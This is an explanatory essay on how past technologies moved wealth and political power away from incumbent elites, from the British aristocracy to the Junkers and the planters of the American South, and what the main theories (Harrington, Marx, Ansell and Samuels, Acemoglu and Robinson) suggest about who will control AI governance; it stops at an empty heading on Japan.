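# How new technologies have moved political power away from established elites, and what this suggests about who will control AI governance

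## What it means for an elite to lose power

New technologies have repeatedly changed who is richest in a country. Steam-powered spinning and weaving made fortunes for mill owners in early nineteenth-century Lancashire, in north-west England. From the 1870s, railways and steamships carried cheap American grain to Europe and cut the incomes of British landowners, until then among the richest people on the continent. Artificial intelligence (AI) may be causing another such change. Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, said in January 2026 that AI's early gains were going to the owners of models, data and infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026).

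A society's economic base is the assets and activities that produce its largest incomes, such as land, factories or computing power. The incumbent elite is the group that holds most political power when a new technology arrives. That group usually owns much of the economic base too, so the same people can hold both wealth and power for long periods. A new technology can move the economic base to other people within a generation or two, but its effect on political power is much less predictable. Some old elites lost power, others kept it by making deals with the newcomers, and some governments restricted the newcomers by law.

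### Office, influence and veto

Hoffmann-Lange (2018), in *Methods of Elite Identification*, defines elites as the people or groups who regularly and substantially influence a society's important decisions. This influence can come from three kinds of power, and the same people need not hold all three.

Office means holding a government post, such as minister, judge, senior official or legislator. Influence means getting the policies one wants. It does not require office, because officials depend on other people for information and public support. In *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues, 2025), a study of twelve decision makers, a senator said that without interest groups he could not take in all the issues that came before him. Veto means being able to stop policies one does not want, either through a legal right to reject a bill or through the practical ability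 to prevent a government from carrying out a law.

Wealth is separate from all three, though it can help buy any of them. Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts (2023), in *More than one in ten global billionaires have pursued political office*, found that 11 percent of the world's billionaires had held or sought office, but only 3.7 percent of American ones. The study covers only formal politics, and rich donors or large employers may get the policies they want without standing for election, so the lower American figure doesn't show that American billionaires are politically weak.

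Offices are the easiest kind of power to count, because a researcher can list the top posts and find out who filled them, even in the distant past. But Hoffmann-Lange warns that power never matches position perfectly. To measure influence and veto, a researcher has to follow actual decisions, as the political scientist Robert Dahl did for the American city of New Haven in *Who Governs?* (1961). Of the 50 people who most often got proposals adopted or stopped, only 11 were among the city's social and economic notables, and only three had succeeded in more than one area of policy.

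Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected a year later that Dahl's method missed the power to keep a proposal from coming up for decision. In 1974 the sociologist Steven Lukes added that the powerful can also shape what other people want, much like the power that critics of newspaper owners have long feared. In *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Baldwin thinks the dispute was mostly about how to measure power rather than what power is, and notes that Dahl had already discussed most of these forms.

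The record of bills alone cannot show whether an elite has lost power. Officials may drop a plan because they expect a powerful group to block it, so the group wins without doing anything. An elite that has not blocked a bill for twenty years may have lost its power, or it may be so strong that nobody dares to introduce a bill it opposes. Historians can learn which plans ministers gave up, and why, only from letters, drafts and cabinet papers.

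The British House of Lords shows how much an elite's different kinds of power can diverge. In 1900, nearly all members of this unelected upper house of Parliament were hereditary peers, men who had inherited titles such as duke or baron. They could stop any bill. After they rejected the budget of 1909, there were two general elections and then the Parliament Act of 1911. According to UK Parliament, that Act left the Lords a veto only over bills to prolong the life of a Parliament, and let them delay other bills for up to two years. A second Act in 1949 shortened the delay to one year for most bills, according to the Institute for Government.

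The House of Lords lost its veto almost at once, in 1911, but some hereditary peers kept their seats for another 115 years. The *House of Lords Act 1999* removed 667 of them and let up to 92 stay. According to the House of Lords Library, the last of them lost the right to sit on 29 April 2026. In *F.M.L. Thompson looks at the long run of the English aristocracy*, the historian suggested that aristocratic manners and influence stayed very strong until 1939 or 1940. Historians still disagree about when the peers lost their wealth.

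### A class, its families and its institutions

"The aristocracy fell" can mean several things. A class loses power when its members, as a group, no longer hold the posts and decide the policies they once did. A family can lose its money while its class still rules, or stay rich after its class has lost power. An institution loses its role when it can no longer do what it did before, regardless of who its members are.

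The size of an elite depends heavily on where a historian draws its boundary. *The Evolution of the British Aristocracy in the Twentieth Century* lists 371 peers in the Lords in 1830. In *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990), the historian David Cannadine also included baronets with land and squires with well over a thousand acres, which brought the total to about seven thousand men in 1870, according to a review in the London Review of Books. Small squires declined much sooner than dukes, so a historian who counts squires will find an earlier and steeper fall.

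A family can keep its wealth after its class has lost power. The same reviewer described a Duke of Buccleuch who in 1990 still divided the year between three great country houses and a London home, much as his ancestors had, but had no political influence. Estates could also pass intact to the newly rich. Thompson's *English Landed Society in the Twentieth Century* (1991) lists carpet manufacturers, shipowners and newspaper owners among the buyers after the First World War.

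The Parliament Act of 1911 reduced the powers of the House of Lords while aristocrats still filled it. The reform of 2026 left the chamber's powers alone but ended the places reserved for hereditary peers. Even then, 29 of the 85 hereditary members who had held seats that March received life peerages, which let them sit again as individuals. The Lords also still has many wealthy members. *From aristocracy to 'assetocracy'* (Macartney, 2026) found that more than 260 peers held several shareholdings worth over £100,000 each, and that 14 appeared on the *Sunday Times* list of Britain's richest people. These figures do not show that the wealthy members get their way in the Lords, or that the Lords gets its way with the government.

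When an old elite loses power, the newly rich do not necessarily gain it. The *London Review of Books* reviewer complained that Cannadine left open whether self-made millionaires or the professional middle classes replaced the aristocracy. The reviewer leaned towards the professionals for the years after about 1925, but admitted that nobody fully knows.

### Three British cases

The landed aristocracy were the peers and country gentlemen who lived on the rents of large estates. Land gave them tenants, local offices and a hold over elections. Peers in effect nominated hundreds of members of the House of Commons, according to a reviewer in The New York Review of Books. Long-distance transport technology hurt them by exposing their tenants to competition from grain and meat produced in the Americas.

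The cotton masters, who owned the mills of Lancashire, grew rich from steam engines, spinning machines and power looms. Landowners governed the country, so the cotton masters challenged the aristocracy from outside. Their power rested on money, the thousands of people they employed, and organised campaigns, especially the one against the Corn Laws, which were tariffs that kept out foreign grain and kept landlords' rents high.

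The press barons came two generations later. They owned mass-circulation newspapers and used them for their own political aims. The best known were Lord Northcliffe, his brother Lord Rothermere, and Lord Beaverbrook. Fast rotary presses, mechanical typesetting and cheap wood-pulp paper let them sell to millions. Their readership gave them bargaining power, which they used mostly with elected party leaders.

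The British aristocracy did not lose power steadily. First Things' *Aristocrats at Bay*, another review of Cannadine, reports the argument that landed families had as much power in the 1870s as ever, forty years after the parliamentary reforms that supposedly began their decline. A Macmillan textbook describes businessmen as leading the main parties by the end of the century, but this oversimplifies, since the prime minister in 1900 was the Marquess of Salisbury. The Spectator (1996) counted four "more or less aristocratic" prime ministers between 1951 and 1964, long after the great land sales.

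| Date | Event | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| 1832 | The Reform Act gives Manchester and other industrial towns seats in the Commons | Office, slightly |
| 1846 | Parliament repeals the Corn Laws | Influence, towards manufacturers |
| 1867, 1884 | Two further Reform Acts extend the vote to many working men, first in towns and then in the countryside | The landlords' hold on elections |
| 1870s onwards | Cheap grain from the Americas pushes down British farm prices | Landed wealth |
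| 1896 | Alfred Harmsworth, the future Lord Northcliffe, launches the *Daily Mail* | Influence, towards newspaper owners |
| 1911 | The Parliament Act turns the Lords' veto into a power of delay | Veto |
| 1918 | Nearly all men and many women over 30 gain the vote | Control of office, towards voters |
| 1930–31 | Rothermere and Beaverbrook back rival candidates in an attempt to unseat the Conservative leader, Stanley Baldwin, who survives | Influence, tested and found short |
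| 1949 | A second Parliament Act shortens the delay to one year | Veto |
| 1951–64 | Four prime ministers with aristocratic connections hold office in turn | Office, back towards the old elite |
| 1958 | The Life Peerages Act opens the Lords to members who cannot pass on their seats | Office |
| 1999 | Most hereditary peers lose their seats | Office |
| 2026 | The remaining hereditary seats go | Office |

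### Who could control AI governance

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, government decisions and company rules that determine how people build and use AI. Examples include a statute that requires safety tests, a technical standard for reporting accidents, a government's refusal to license the export of advanced chips, and a company's decision not to release a model. Company rules are an unusual case because they may bind millions of users, though the people who write them hold no government post and need nobody's vote.

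Much of the field is international, and participation is lopsided. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, cites a United Nations report on some of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI. The seven wealthy countries of the G7 had joined every one of them, and more than a hundred countries had joined none. The essay's own argument is that the most important divide may run between governments and companies, with power moving towards the companies. Six groups have some claim to be in the running:

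- National governments and their security agencies, which can pass laws, ban or buy systems, and compel firms to obey. *Silicon Sovereigns* doubts that they can use these powers well, since companies' lawyers have far outmatched theirs in cases under existing law.
- Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are examples. They own the models, know most about them, and write the rules for their use.
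- Suppliers of chips, cloud computing and electric power. Nobody can train a large model without them, so a refusal to supply could work as a veto.
- Older industries such as banking, publishing and car-making, which may lose business to AI or come to depend on it, and which have long-standing ties to lawmakers.
- AI researchers, whose skills companies and regulators both want, and who can resign, publish or change sides.
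- Voters and workers. Voters choose who holds office. Workers can withhold their labour, a threat that counts for as long as employers need it.

Writers on technology and politics have given four broad answers to the question of which kind of group ends up with power. The first is that whoever owns the source of the largest incomes will eventually govern. The second is that incumbents decide the outcome by blocking the technology, making concessions, or absorbing the newly rich through marriage, titles and alliances. The third is that the state will take control in the end, because it has the courts, taxes and armed force to bring any owner under its authority. The fourth is that people gain a say when rulers or owners need their work, taxes or military service, and may lose it when that need ends.

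## The view that power follows the productive asset

James Harrington, a former attendant to Charles I, gave this view its classic form in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656). He blamed the English Civil War on a change in who owned the land, while others blamed a bad king, quarrelling factions or a stubborn people.

### Harrington and the balance of land

*Oceana* ties a country's form of government to who owns its land. If one man owns about three quarters of the land, the government will be an absolute monarchy, as Harrington believed the Ottoman Empire was. If the nobles and clergy own that much, the king has to share power with them. If the land is spread so widely that no small group owns more than everybody else, the country will be a commonwealth, or republic. Harrington reasoned that an army has to eat, so soldiers will in the end obey whoever owns the fields that feed them. A ruler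 could use force to maintain a government that did not match the distribution of land, but Harrington expected such governments to be "of short continuance".

Harrington then applied the rule to England. After the Norman Conquest, by his reckoning, about 250 lords held nearly all the estates that supplied the king's soldiers, so the lords could make and unmake kings. Henry VII owed his crown to these men and feared them. His laws protected small farms, stopped nobles from keeping armed followers, and made it easier for nobles to sell land. Henry VIII closed the monasteries, and much of their land went to commoners. By Elizabeth's reign commoners held the greater share of the land, and the House of Commons was growing bolder. When Charles I quarrelled with it, he had no nobility strong enough to protect him. Harrington concluded that the old government had already dissolved and that this caused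 the Civil War.

The transfer of land that altered politics happened because two kings had changed the law, which is awkward for the view that power follows property. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson later made a similar argument against Marx.

Harrington also doubted that money could give power as land did. A rich man without land might stir up trouble, but his wealth had no root and was "upon the wing". He made an exception for places that lived by trade and had little land, such as Holland or Genoa, where treasure could count for as much as land. Applying his rule to factories or computers requires treating the whole modern economy like Holland's. That seems reasonable for data centres, which stand on land and need a power supply, but less obviously so for a trained AI model, which is a file that a thief can copy.

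### Marx and the fetters

Two centuries later, Karl Marx gave technology the role that Harrington had given land law. In the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), Marx argued that people produce things with certain tools, machines and skills, which he called the forces of production. They do so under certain relations of production, which in legal terms are rules about who owns what and who works for whom. In his account, these relations form the economic structure of a society, and its law and politics are a "superstructure" built on that foundation.

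At first, property rules help production grow. As technology improves, the same rules start to hold production back and become "fetters". A period of social revolution follows, and the change in the economic foundation transforms the law and politics built on it "sooner or later".

That last phrase makes the claim hard to test. If an aristocracy is still governing fifty years after the factories arrived, a follower of Marx can answer that the change is still to come. The follower can also cite Marx's claim that no social order disappears before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for. The preface also leaves out most of the politics. Marx wrote that people become conscious of the conflict and fight it out, but did not explain how a manufacturer with a grievance gets a law changed.

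### Ansell and Samuels and the fear of confiscation

*Inequality and Democratisation*, by Ansell and Samuels, argues that the pressure for democracy usually came from people who were already getting rich. Under an autocracy the newly rich have no vote, and the government may take their property. They have more to lose as they grow richer, so they push for political rights to protect what they own. Many political scientists had instead explained democracy by the demands of the poor. In their account, a ruling elite gives people the vote when it does not expect them to tax away too much of its wealth.

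They set this out as a game with three groups. A landed elite governs and owns most of the land. A bourgeoisie, meaning the owners of industry and trade, earns most of the income from industry. The masses are most of the population, and in the basic version they do nothing. The elite moves first and can either share power with the bourgeoisie, which the paper calls partial democracy, or refuse. If it refuses, the bourgeoisie can put up with this or rebel. Rebellion pays when

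p × [(a − d) × Y + G] > c

Here Y is the bourgeoisie's income, a is the share of it the elite takes, and d is the tax rate the bourgeoisie would set if it governed. G is the value the bourgeoisie puts on the public services this tax would buy, p is its chance of winning, and c is the cost of fighting.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the elite takes 40 percent of the bourgeoisie's income, the bourgeoisie would set a tax of 20 percent, the services are worth 2 and a rebellion costs 10. With an income of 20 and a one in four chance of winning, the bourgeoisie's expected gain is 0.25 × (0.2 × 20 + 2) = 1.5. This is less than the cost, so it does not rebel. If its income rises to 100 and the extra money raises its chance of winning to one in two, the expected gain is 0.5 × (0.2 × 100 + 2) = 11, and rebellion is worth the cost. The elite can make the same calculation and may give way before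 anyone fights.

Ansell and Samuels expected democracy to follow from unequal incomes combined with fairly equal landholding, because an elite that holds more land is richer and harder to beat. One of their comparisons uses the Gini coefficient, which measures income inequality from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has it all. The coefficient was 0.51 in Britain in 1867, when the Second Reform Act extended the vote. In China in 1880 it was 0.24, because almost everybody was equally poor and there was hardly any rising class to make demands.

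They also tested the idea on data from 1850 to 1993. Moving from nearly the lowest to nearly the highest income inequality made an autocracy four to six times more likely to become democratic in a given year. The same move in rural inequality made it eight to twelve times less likely to do so. Neither result was statistically significant in their strictest test, which compared each country only with itself and allowed for worldwide changes from year to year. That test also lost a third of the cases, so it may have been too weak to detect an effect. The data cover only how unequal countries were and when their regimes changed, so they cannot show who pushed for the change.

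Ansell and Samuels later made the same case at book length in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014). For AI, though, the most important result may be a less noticed one in their earlier paper. They found that inequality had no reliable effect on countries that were already partly or fully democratic, and concluded that the demand for protection from the state matters most under autocracy. The owners of American AI companies already have votes, courts and secure property, so this motive is probably weaker for them, unless they come to fear that the government will nationalise their companies or force them to share their models.

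### From wealth to rules

The three accounts can be joined into one sequence:

1. A new asset earns more than the old one. An acre with a steam-powered mill on it brings in far more than an acre of wheat.
2. Its owners grow rich and learn to act together, through trade associations, newspapers or parties.
3. They want something that only the state can give, such as secure property, lower tariffs or a seat in the legislature, and they press for it.
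4. Those in office give way or lose their places, and the rules change.

Each step can fail. New owners may be rich but divided, or may be content to make money and leave government to others.

Under feudal law, political power came directly with land. Claassen's *Property and Political Power* describes France before 1789, drawing on the historian Rafe Blaufarb. A lord's tenants owed him loyalty as well as dues, and he judged their civil and criminal cases. The crown also sold posts in the courts, the bureaucracy and the army, and the buyers could resell them or borrow against them. In August 1789 the revolutionary assembly abolished the feudal system and tried to separate private property from public power.

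Claassen thinks the separation of property from political power has partly broken down, because owners can still use spare wealth to gain such power, for instance through lobbying. But this now takes effort and money and may not work. Owning an estate once made a duke a judge, whereas the owner of a cotton mill or a data centre gets no office with the property and has to persuade or pay officeholders.

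### Why owning the old capital was not enough

The decline of the aristocracy is a reason to doubt that today's owners will stay on top in an economy run by AI. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, landowners controlled politics and owned most of the capital, which factories, canals and railways needed in large amounts. They still lost most of their relative power over the next one or two hundred years.

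This comparison usually comes up in arguments about humanity as a whole. Some people hope that if AI systems did nearly all the work, humans could live on the profits as landlords once lived on rents. The aristocracy's decline is a reason to doubt that. It is equally relevant to which humans will have power, since the people who own the most today may not own the assets that bring power in the future.

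One explanation is that wealth shifted from farmland to mills, mines and machines. Landowners knew what a farm should yield, but judging and running the new assets took different knowledge. A manufacturer could start with a small loan and one workshop and use the profits to open another, without needing much from a landowner.

Landowners could not simply buy a share of everything new, because most of the growth came from a few industries and from firms that had not existed before. Investors still have this problem, since a fund that tracks a stock market index holds large, established companies and misses most start-ups until they have grown.

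Suppose, to use invented figures, that the old fortunes are worth 100 and grow by 1 percent a year, while a new sector worth 10 grows by 5 percent a year.

| Years from the start | Old fortunes | New sector | Old fortunes' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 20 | 122 | 27 | 82% |
| 40 | 149 | 70 | 68% |
| 60 | 182 | 187 | 49% |

Nobody has taken anything from the old owners, who are 82 percent richer than when they began, but their share of the total has fallen from nearly all to less than half. Had they bought half the new sector at the start, for 5 of their 100, they would have kept about 72 percent of the total after 60 years. So they lacked knowledge more than money. Real landowners had it harder, because the sector in the example can be bought in the first year, while many of the firms that made the great industrial fortunes did not yet exist.

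Newcomers also gained wealth because the old owners could not tell how much to charge. A landlord who knew what a farm produced could set a rent that took nearly all of the tenant's surplus. He did not know what a mill would earn on the same land, but the manufacturer did, so the manufacturer kept most of the gain. If newcomers take 1 percent of all wealth in each round of growth, the old owners still have about 90 percent after ten rounds, but if newcomers take half each time, the old owners have only about a thousandth. How quickly an old elite loses its position therefore depends on the share newcomers take, which nobody can know in advance for AI.

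Even lasting ownership may not bring control. Shareholders know less about a company than its managers do, and those with stakes in hundreds of firms pay little attention to any one of them. Conversely, people might keep political power for some time after their share of the economy had shrunk, because they would still control governments. This is a large concession for the view that power follows wealth.

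Critics of the comparison have pointed out that many heirs of noble families, in Britain and elsewhere, are still very rich. But a count that starts from today's dukes leaves out the families ruined by revolutions, land reforms and debts, and a surviving fortune, like the Duke of Buccleuch's, need not bring political influence.

A better objection is that the aristocracy never acted as one body. Each landowner could lease out a coal seam or buy railway shares, and many profited from industry even as it weakened their class. No individual landowner could have stopped this. Something similar could happen with AI if banks, publishers and government departments each gained from adopting it but together came to depend on a few suppliers.

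The objection that matters most for AI is that owners with loyal workers might not need to understand the productive asset themselves. Suppose that aristocrats had owned 80 percent of the capital and that 80 percent of manufacturers and workers had been devoted entirely to enriching them. The aristocrats would not have needed to understand cotton, because loyal people would have understood it for them and handed over the profits. No real workforce is that loyal, but AI systems that reliably did what their owners wanted might be. If so, the owners could avoid much of the leakage that weakened the landowners. Current methods of making AI systems follow instructions are imperfect, so owners cannot yet count on this.

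### Families can recover when a class is overthrown

The American South is an unusually clean test of what happens to families that lose their main asset. In 1860 about half of all wealth there was in enslaved people, although only 21 percent of white households owned any. Emancipation wiped out that wealth, and slaveholders outside the District of Columbia received no compensation. Between 1860 and 1870 the wealth of the median white Southern household fell by 38 percent, and that of households at the 90th percentile by 75 percent.

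Ager, Boustan and Eriksson followed these families through the census in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (2021). According to their 2019 working paper, they traced about 200,000 household heads from 1860 to 1870, 350,000 of that generation's sons to 1900, and 130,000 grandsons to 1940. They compared families that were equally rich in 1860 but held different amounts of their wealth in slaves. For most families they estimated slaveholding by surname, since some surnames were much more common among slaveholders in a given county. They also matched about 20,000 household heads directly to the 1860 census list of slaveholders.

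Fathers who had owned more slaves lost more wealth. Those who had owned 18 or more in 1860 held about 20 percent less wealth in 1870 than men who had been equally rich but had owned one slave. The estimate based on surnames was larger, with slaveholders holding 38 percent less wealth than non-slaveholders who had been equally rich. In an interview on the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Boustan put the extra loss at around 20 percent for slaveholders in general and 50 to 70 percent for the largest.

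Compared with other Southerners, the sons had almost entirely recovered by 1900, and the grandsons had caught up completely by 1940, though the South as a whole stayed poorer than the North. The figure for sons is less certain than the one for fathers, because the 1900 census did not ask about wealth, and Ager and colleagues had to estimate it from a man's occupation and where he lived.

They doubt that inherited ability explains the recovery, and think social connections are the most likely cause. Sons of slaveholders tended to marry into other slaveholding families, often ones that had lost less than their own. The working paper cites a study of North Carolina in which more than 60 percent of textile mill owners came from prominent planter or farming families. Most Southern landowners had also kept their land. Planters lobbied for laws that gave landowners first claim on indebted tenants'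 crops, and for laws meant to stop freed people from leaving for better work.

This evidence both supports and weakens the view that power follows the productive asset. The families whose asset was destroyed did not fall to the bottom for good, and some soon became owners of the new mills. That fits the idea that a family has to own the next productive asset to stay on top. But they became owners partly through connections and favourable laws, which had outlasted the old asset. The study measures wealth and schooling but does not track who held office. In this case, war and law destroyed the old wealth, whereas AI would more likely leave the old assets in place and make them matter less.

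### The forecast for AI

If this view is right, the owners of AI models and computing power will come to write the rules for AI. Their incomes will overtake those of older industries, and they will organise and press governments for the laws they want. Officials will increasingly adopt those laws or be replaced by people who will. Banks, publishers and carmakers would keep their influence only if they invested in AI early enough. If a government kept passing strict AI laws against the owners' wishes long after AI had become the largest source of income, that would be strong evidence against the view. But Marx's phrase "sooner or later" sets no deadline, so supporters could discount that evidence for some time.

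The forecast does not show which owners would win. A model cannot run without chips, data centres and electricity, and different companies may own each of them. Harrington thought that an even balance was the most dangerous, with the nobles holding about half the property and the people the other half, because neither side could govern securely until it had ruined the other. By that reasoning, if the income from AI were split evenly between the companies that train models and those that supply the computing power, they would probably have a long fight over the rules.

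## The view that incumbents decide: blocking, conceding or absorbing

Harrington blamed the fall of the English monarchy on two kings who let land pass to commoners. If they had foreseen the result, they could have left the old laws alone. When a new source of wealth appears, people in power often have a similar choice. They can block it, give its owners a share of power, or bring those owners into their own ranks.

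*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2002, published in 2006 with the same main results) presents a mathematical model of when rulers keep a technology out. The rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted railways and factories for much of the early nineteenth century, even though rulers collect more tax from a richer country. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this resistance to the political replacement effect, which is rulers' fear that an innovation will make it easier to remove them. They pointed out that this reverses Marx's order of causes, because the struggle for political power determines whether the economy changes at all.

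### The ruler's gamble

The model has one ruler, many citizens and an endless supply of possible new rulers. Each citizen produces an amount A, which depends on the country's technology and on the laws that help or hinder production. Adopting a new technology costs nothing and raises output from A to α × A, so α = 1.1 means a gain of 10 percent. The ruler lives on taxes, and a ruler who loses office gets nothing from then on. In each period, events happen in this order:

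1. The ruler decides whether to adopt the new technology.
2. Chance sets the cost of replacing him. This can be negative, for instance if he is so incompetent that the country would gain from his going.
3. The citizens see the cost and either keep him or replace him.
4. A new ruler, if there is one, decides whether to adopt the technology. He always does, because he already has the office and wants the extra tax.
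5. Whoever is now in power sets the tax rate. There is a ceiling, because citizens who face too high a rate switch to work that he cannot tax.

Two numbers describe how secure the ruler is. The first, μ, is his incumbency advantage, which is the average cost, as a share of output, of replacing a ruler who has adopted the technology. The second, γ, measures how much innovation erodes that advantage. If he blocks the technology, the average cost of replacing him is γ × μ, where γ is at least 1. The actual cost is equally likely to fall anywhere within 0.5 of the average.

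If the ruler has adopted the technology, a successor has nothing extra to offer, so the citizens replace him only when the cost is below zero. He therefore survives with probability ½ + μ. If he has refused, a successor would bring the gain of α − 1, so the citizens keep him only when replacing him costs at least that much. His chance of survival is then ½ + γμ − (α − 1). Adopting also makes the office worth α times as much, so he innovates when

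α × P[½ + μ] ≥ P[½ + γμ − (α − 1)]

where P keeps each probability between 0 and 1. The table shows what three rulers do when α is 1.1 and γ is 3.

| Incumbency advantage (μ) | Chance of survival if he adopts | That chance × 1.1 | Chance of survival if he refuses | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopts |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 1.00 | Blocks |
| 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.045 | 1.00 | Adopts |

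With these numbers, rulers block when μ lies between about 0.08 and 0.41. A ruler with no advantage will probably fall if he denies people the gain, so adopting is his best chance. For a ruler who is nearly impossible to remove, 10 percent more revenue is worth a 5-point drop in his chance of keeping power. A half-secure ruler is perfectly safe as long as nothing changes, and 10 percent more revenue does not make up for a 30 percent chance of losing everything if he adopts.

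With γ still at 3, no ruler blocks a technology that raises output by more than about 30 percent. Whatever the value of γ, no ruler with any incumbency advantage blocks one that doubles output. He has at least an even chance of surviving if he adopts it, and an even chance of twice his present income is worth as much to him as keeping that income for certain.

### Why change makes rulers easier to remove

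If γ were 1, innovation would not erode the ruler's advantage and nobody would block it. Acemoglu and Robinson assumed that γ can be higher, and gave several reasons. A new technology may enrich a rival group, which can then spend more on the contest for power, as industrialists did in the nineteenth century. It may also weaken a ruler's defences by making it harder to predict where threats will arise. A ruler with 100 regiments who knows that only two of his ten provinces are dangerous can send 50 to each. If factories and railways leave him unsure where trouble will start, he has to spread the regiments across all ten provinces, with ten in each.

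Incumbents also face a selection effect. A ruler holds office because he was good at winning power under the old conditions. When conditions change, he may be no better suited to the new ones than anyone else, and he would then lose an advantage even if the new technology did nothing for his enemies.

### Land rents and foreign armies

Rulers often had income besides taxes on the new economy, especially from land worked by serfs. Acemoglu and Robinson added this to their model as a fixed rent that comes with office and does not grow with technology. It makes blocking more likely, because the ruler has more to lose and the innovation improves only part of his income. If the secure ruler in the table (μ = 0.45) values next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, he adopts the technology when he has only taxes, but blocks it once his rents exceed about 2.2 times his tax revenue. Large rents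 can also lead rulers to block technologies that would double output.

An educated workforce has the opposite effect, since it raises what the new industries can earn. But schooling may also help people organise against the ruler, so he may have reason to hold back education too. With rents in the model, blocking need not be permanent. Some rulers lose power despite blocking, their successors adopt the technology, and output rises slowly until taxes matter more to rulers than rents. After that no ruler blocks, though reaching that point may take a very long time.

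A foreign threat makes rulers less likely to block a new technology, because a backward country is easier to invade. Suppose a ruler has a 50 percent chance of escaping conquest if he refuses the technology and a 55 percent chance if he adopts it. In the original example, the range in which rulers block then narrows from 0.08–0.41 to about 0.11–0.33, so a ruler at 0.4 who would have blocked without the threat now adopts.

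### Why the winners cannot buy off the losers

Since a new technology makes the whole country richer, its supporters could in theory pay the ruler to accept it and still be better off. Acemoglu and Robinson think such a deal fails because the ruler would have to give up his power first and collect the money later, when he could no longer make anyone pay.

Many economists had instead explained the blocking of new technology by economic losses, with monopolists or craftsmen resisting machines that would ruin their trade. *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) had already suggested that the groups that matter most are those who would lose political power. A group that loses money but stays in government can tax the winners to cover its losses, and a group with little hold on the government can seldom stop anything. The Luddites, English textile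 workers who broke new machines in the 1810s, stood to lose a lot economically but had little hold on the government, which crushed them.

In his *Nobel Lecture*, Acemoglu (2025) gave economic losers a larger role in explaining why elites resist technology. A ruling elite that is sure of its power may still resist a technology if it has no practical way to tax the people who gain from it. This weakens the claim that secure rulers let technology in.

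The same lack of trust helps explain why elites sometimes concede power. Suppose a crowd threatens revolution and the rich offer higher wages or lower taxes. The crowd knows that the rich can withdraw these concessions once it has gone home. Giving people the vote is harder to reverse, so it makes the promise of better treatment believable. In Acemoglu's account, this is why elites extend the vote when they fear revolution.

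An elite that concedes the vote can still keep much of its power. In *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas*, Acemoglu and Robinson distinguish the power that laws and elections assign from the power that comes from wealth, weapons or organisation. When a small elite loses the first kind, it can put more effort into the second, for example by bribing politicians, taking control of parties or using violence. Their main case is the American South, where the planter families who recovered after emancipation kept a system of large plantations and badly paid labour. In 1900 all but two states outside the South required children to attend school, while in the South only Kentucky did. The South's average income stayed at about half the national level until the 1940s.

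### Russia and Austria-Hungary

Some in the Habsburg and Russian governments said openly that they feared new technology for political reasons. Emperor Francis I of Austria rejected plans for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". His empire's first steam railway opened only after he died in 1835. Friedrich von Gentz, an official in Vienna, said that the government did not want the masses to become prosperous and independent, and asked: "How could we otherwise rule over them?" In Russia, the finance minister, Count Kankrin, objected that railways encouraged pointless travel and a restless spirit.

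Both governments changed course after a shock. After the revolutions of 1848, the Habsburg monarchy freed its peasants and began to promote industry. Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, and Alexander II responded by building railways, freeing the serfs and reforming the courts. The old fears turned out to be reasonable, because industry brought workers together in the cities, and strikes in 1902 and 1903 led up to the revolution of 1905. Acemoglu and Robinson add that landowners in both empires had unusually high rents to protect, because peasants still owed them labour.

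Russia built at least two railway lines under Nicholas I, who reigned from 1825 to 1855, although they write that it built only one. A short line from St Petersburg to Tsarskoye Selo opened in 1837, and a much longer one to Moscow opened in 1851. Nicholas pushed the Moscow line through against the doubts of most of his ministers. This complicates their account, because the tsar wanted at least one big railway and the resistance came partly from within his own government.

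The timing is also a problem. The table shows the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates of industrial output per head, which Acemoglu and Robinson use, with Britain's level in 1900 set at 100.

| Country | 1800 | 1860 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 16 | 64 | 115 |
| Germany | 8 | 15 | 85 |
| Austria-Hungary | 7 | 11 | 32 |
| Russia | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Japan | 7 | 7 | 20 |

In 1860 Germany was only slightly ahead of Austria-Hungary. The big gap opened later, when Habsburg rulers had stopped trying to keep industry out. Blocking may have set Austria-Hungary back some decades, and old habits may have outlived the policy, but something else must explain much of the difference between 32 and 85.

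### Germany and the alliance of iron and rye

The Junkers, the landed nobility of eastern Prussia, are the best example of absorption. In the first half of the nineteenth century, Prussian officials distrusted railways, and landowners feared that factories would spread socialism. From the 1850s the old rulers and parts of the middle class, both afraid of peasants and workers, formed an alliance. Later in the century it became the coalition of "iron and rye", in which heavy industry and the Junkers backed each other's interests, including tariffs on imported grain.

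The constitution of 1871 also protected the Junkers, because Prussia had 17 of the 58 votes in the Bundesrat, the federal council, and its conservative elite could in practice stop national laws it disliked. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that the Junkers were now secure enough to let industry grow. The Junkers also had less to lose than Russian nobles, because reforms during the Napoleonic Wars had already loosened the old ties between lords and peasants.

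One piece of their evidence that Junkers opposed industry before 1848 seems to describe a later period. The historian they quote also names the Bund der Landwirte, a league that landowners founded only in 1893, when the coalition with industry was well established. The Junkers seem to have accepted steelworks in the Ruhr, in the west, while still resisting factories near their own estates, where these would have competed for farm workers.

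*Trade shocks, labour markets and migration in the First Globalisation*, by Bräuer and Kersting, helps show how much pressure the coalition was under. It studies the effects of cheap American grain on Prussia between 1870 and 1913 by comparing counties that grew different crops, since imports hit some crops harder than others. It uses Italian and American trade figures to separate the foreign shock from changes inside Prussia. In the counties hit hardest, the employment rate and total income fell, but income per head did not, and politics did not become more polarised. Bräuer and Kersting attribute the last two results to workers moving away.

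The railways may therefore have helped protect the Junkers, because angry farm labourers who might have turned against them left for the cities instead. The coalition may still have mattered, since the grain tariffs were in force for most of the period and probably limited the damage. The study also does not track landowners' own incomes, which could have fallen while income per head held steady.

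### Japan, where the threat came from outside

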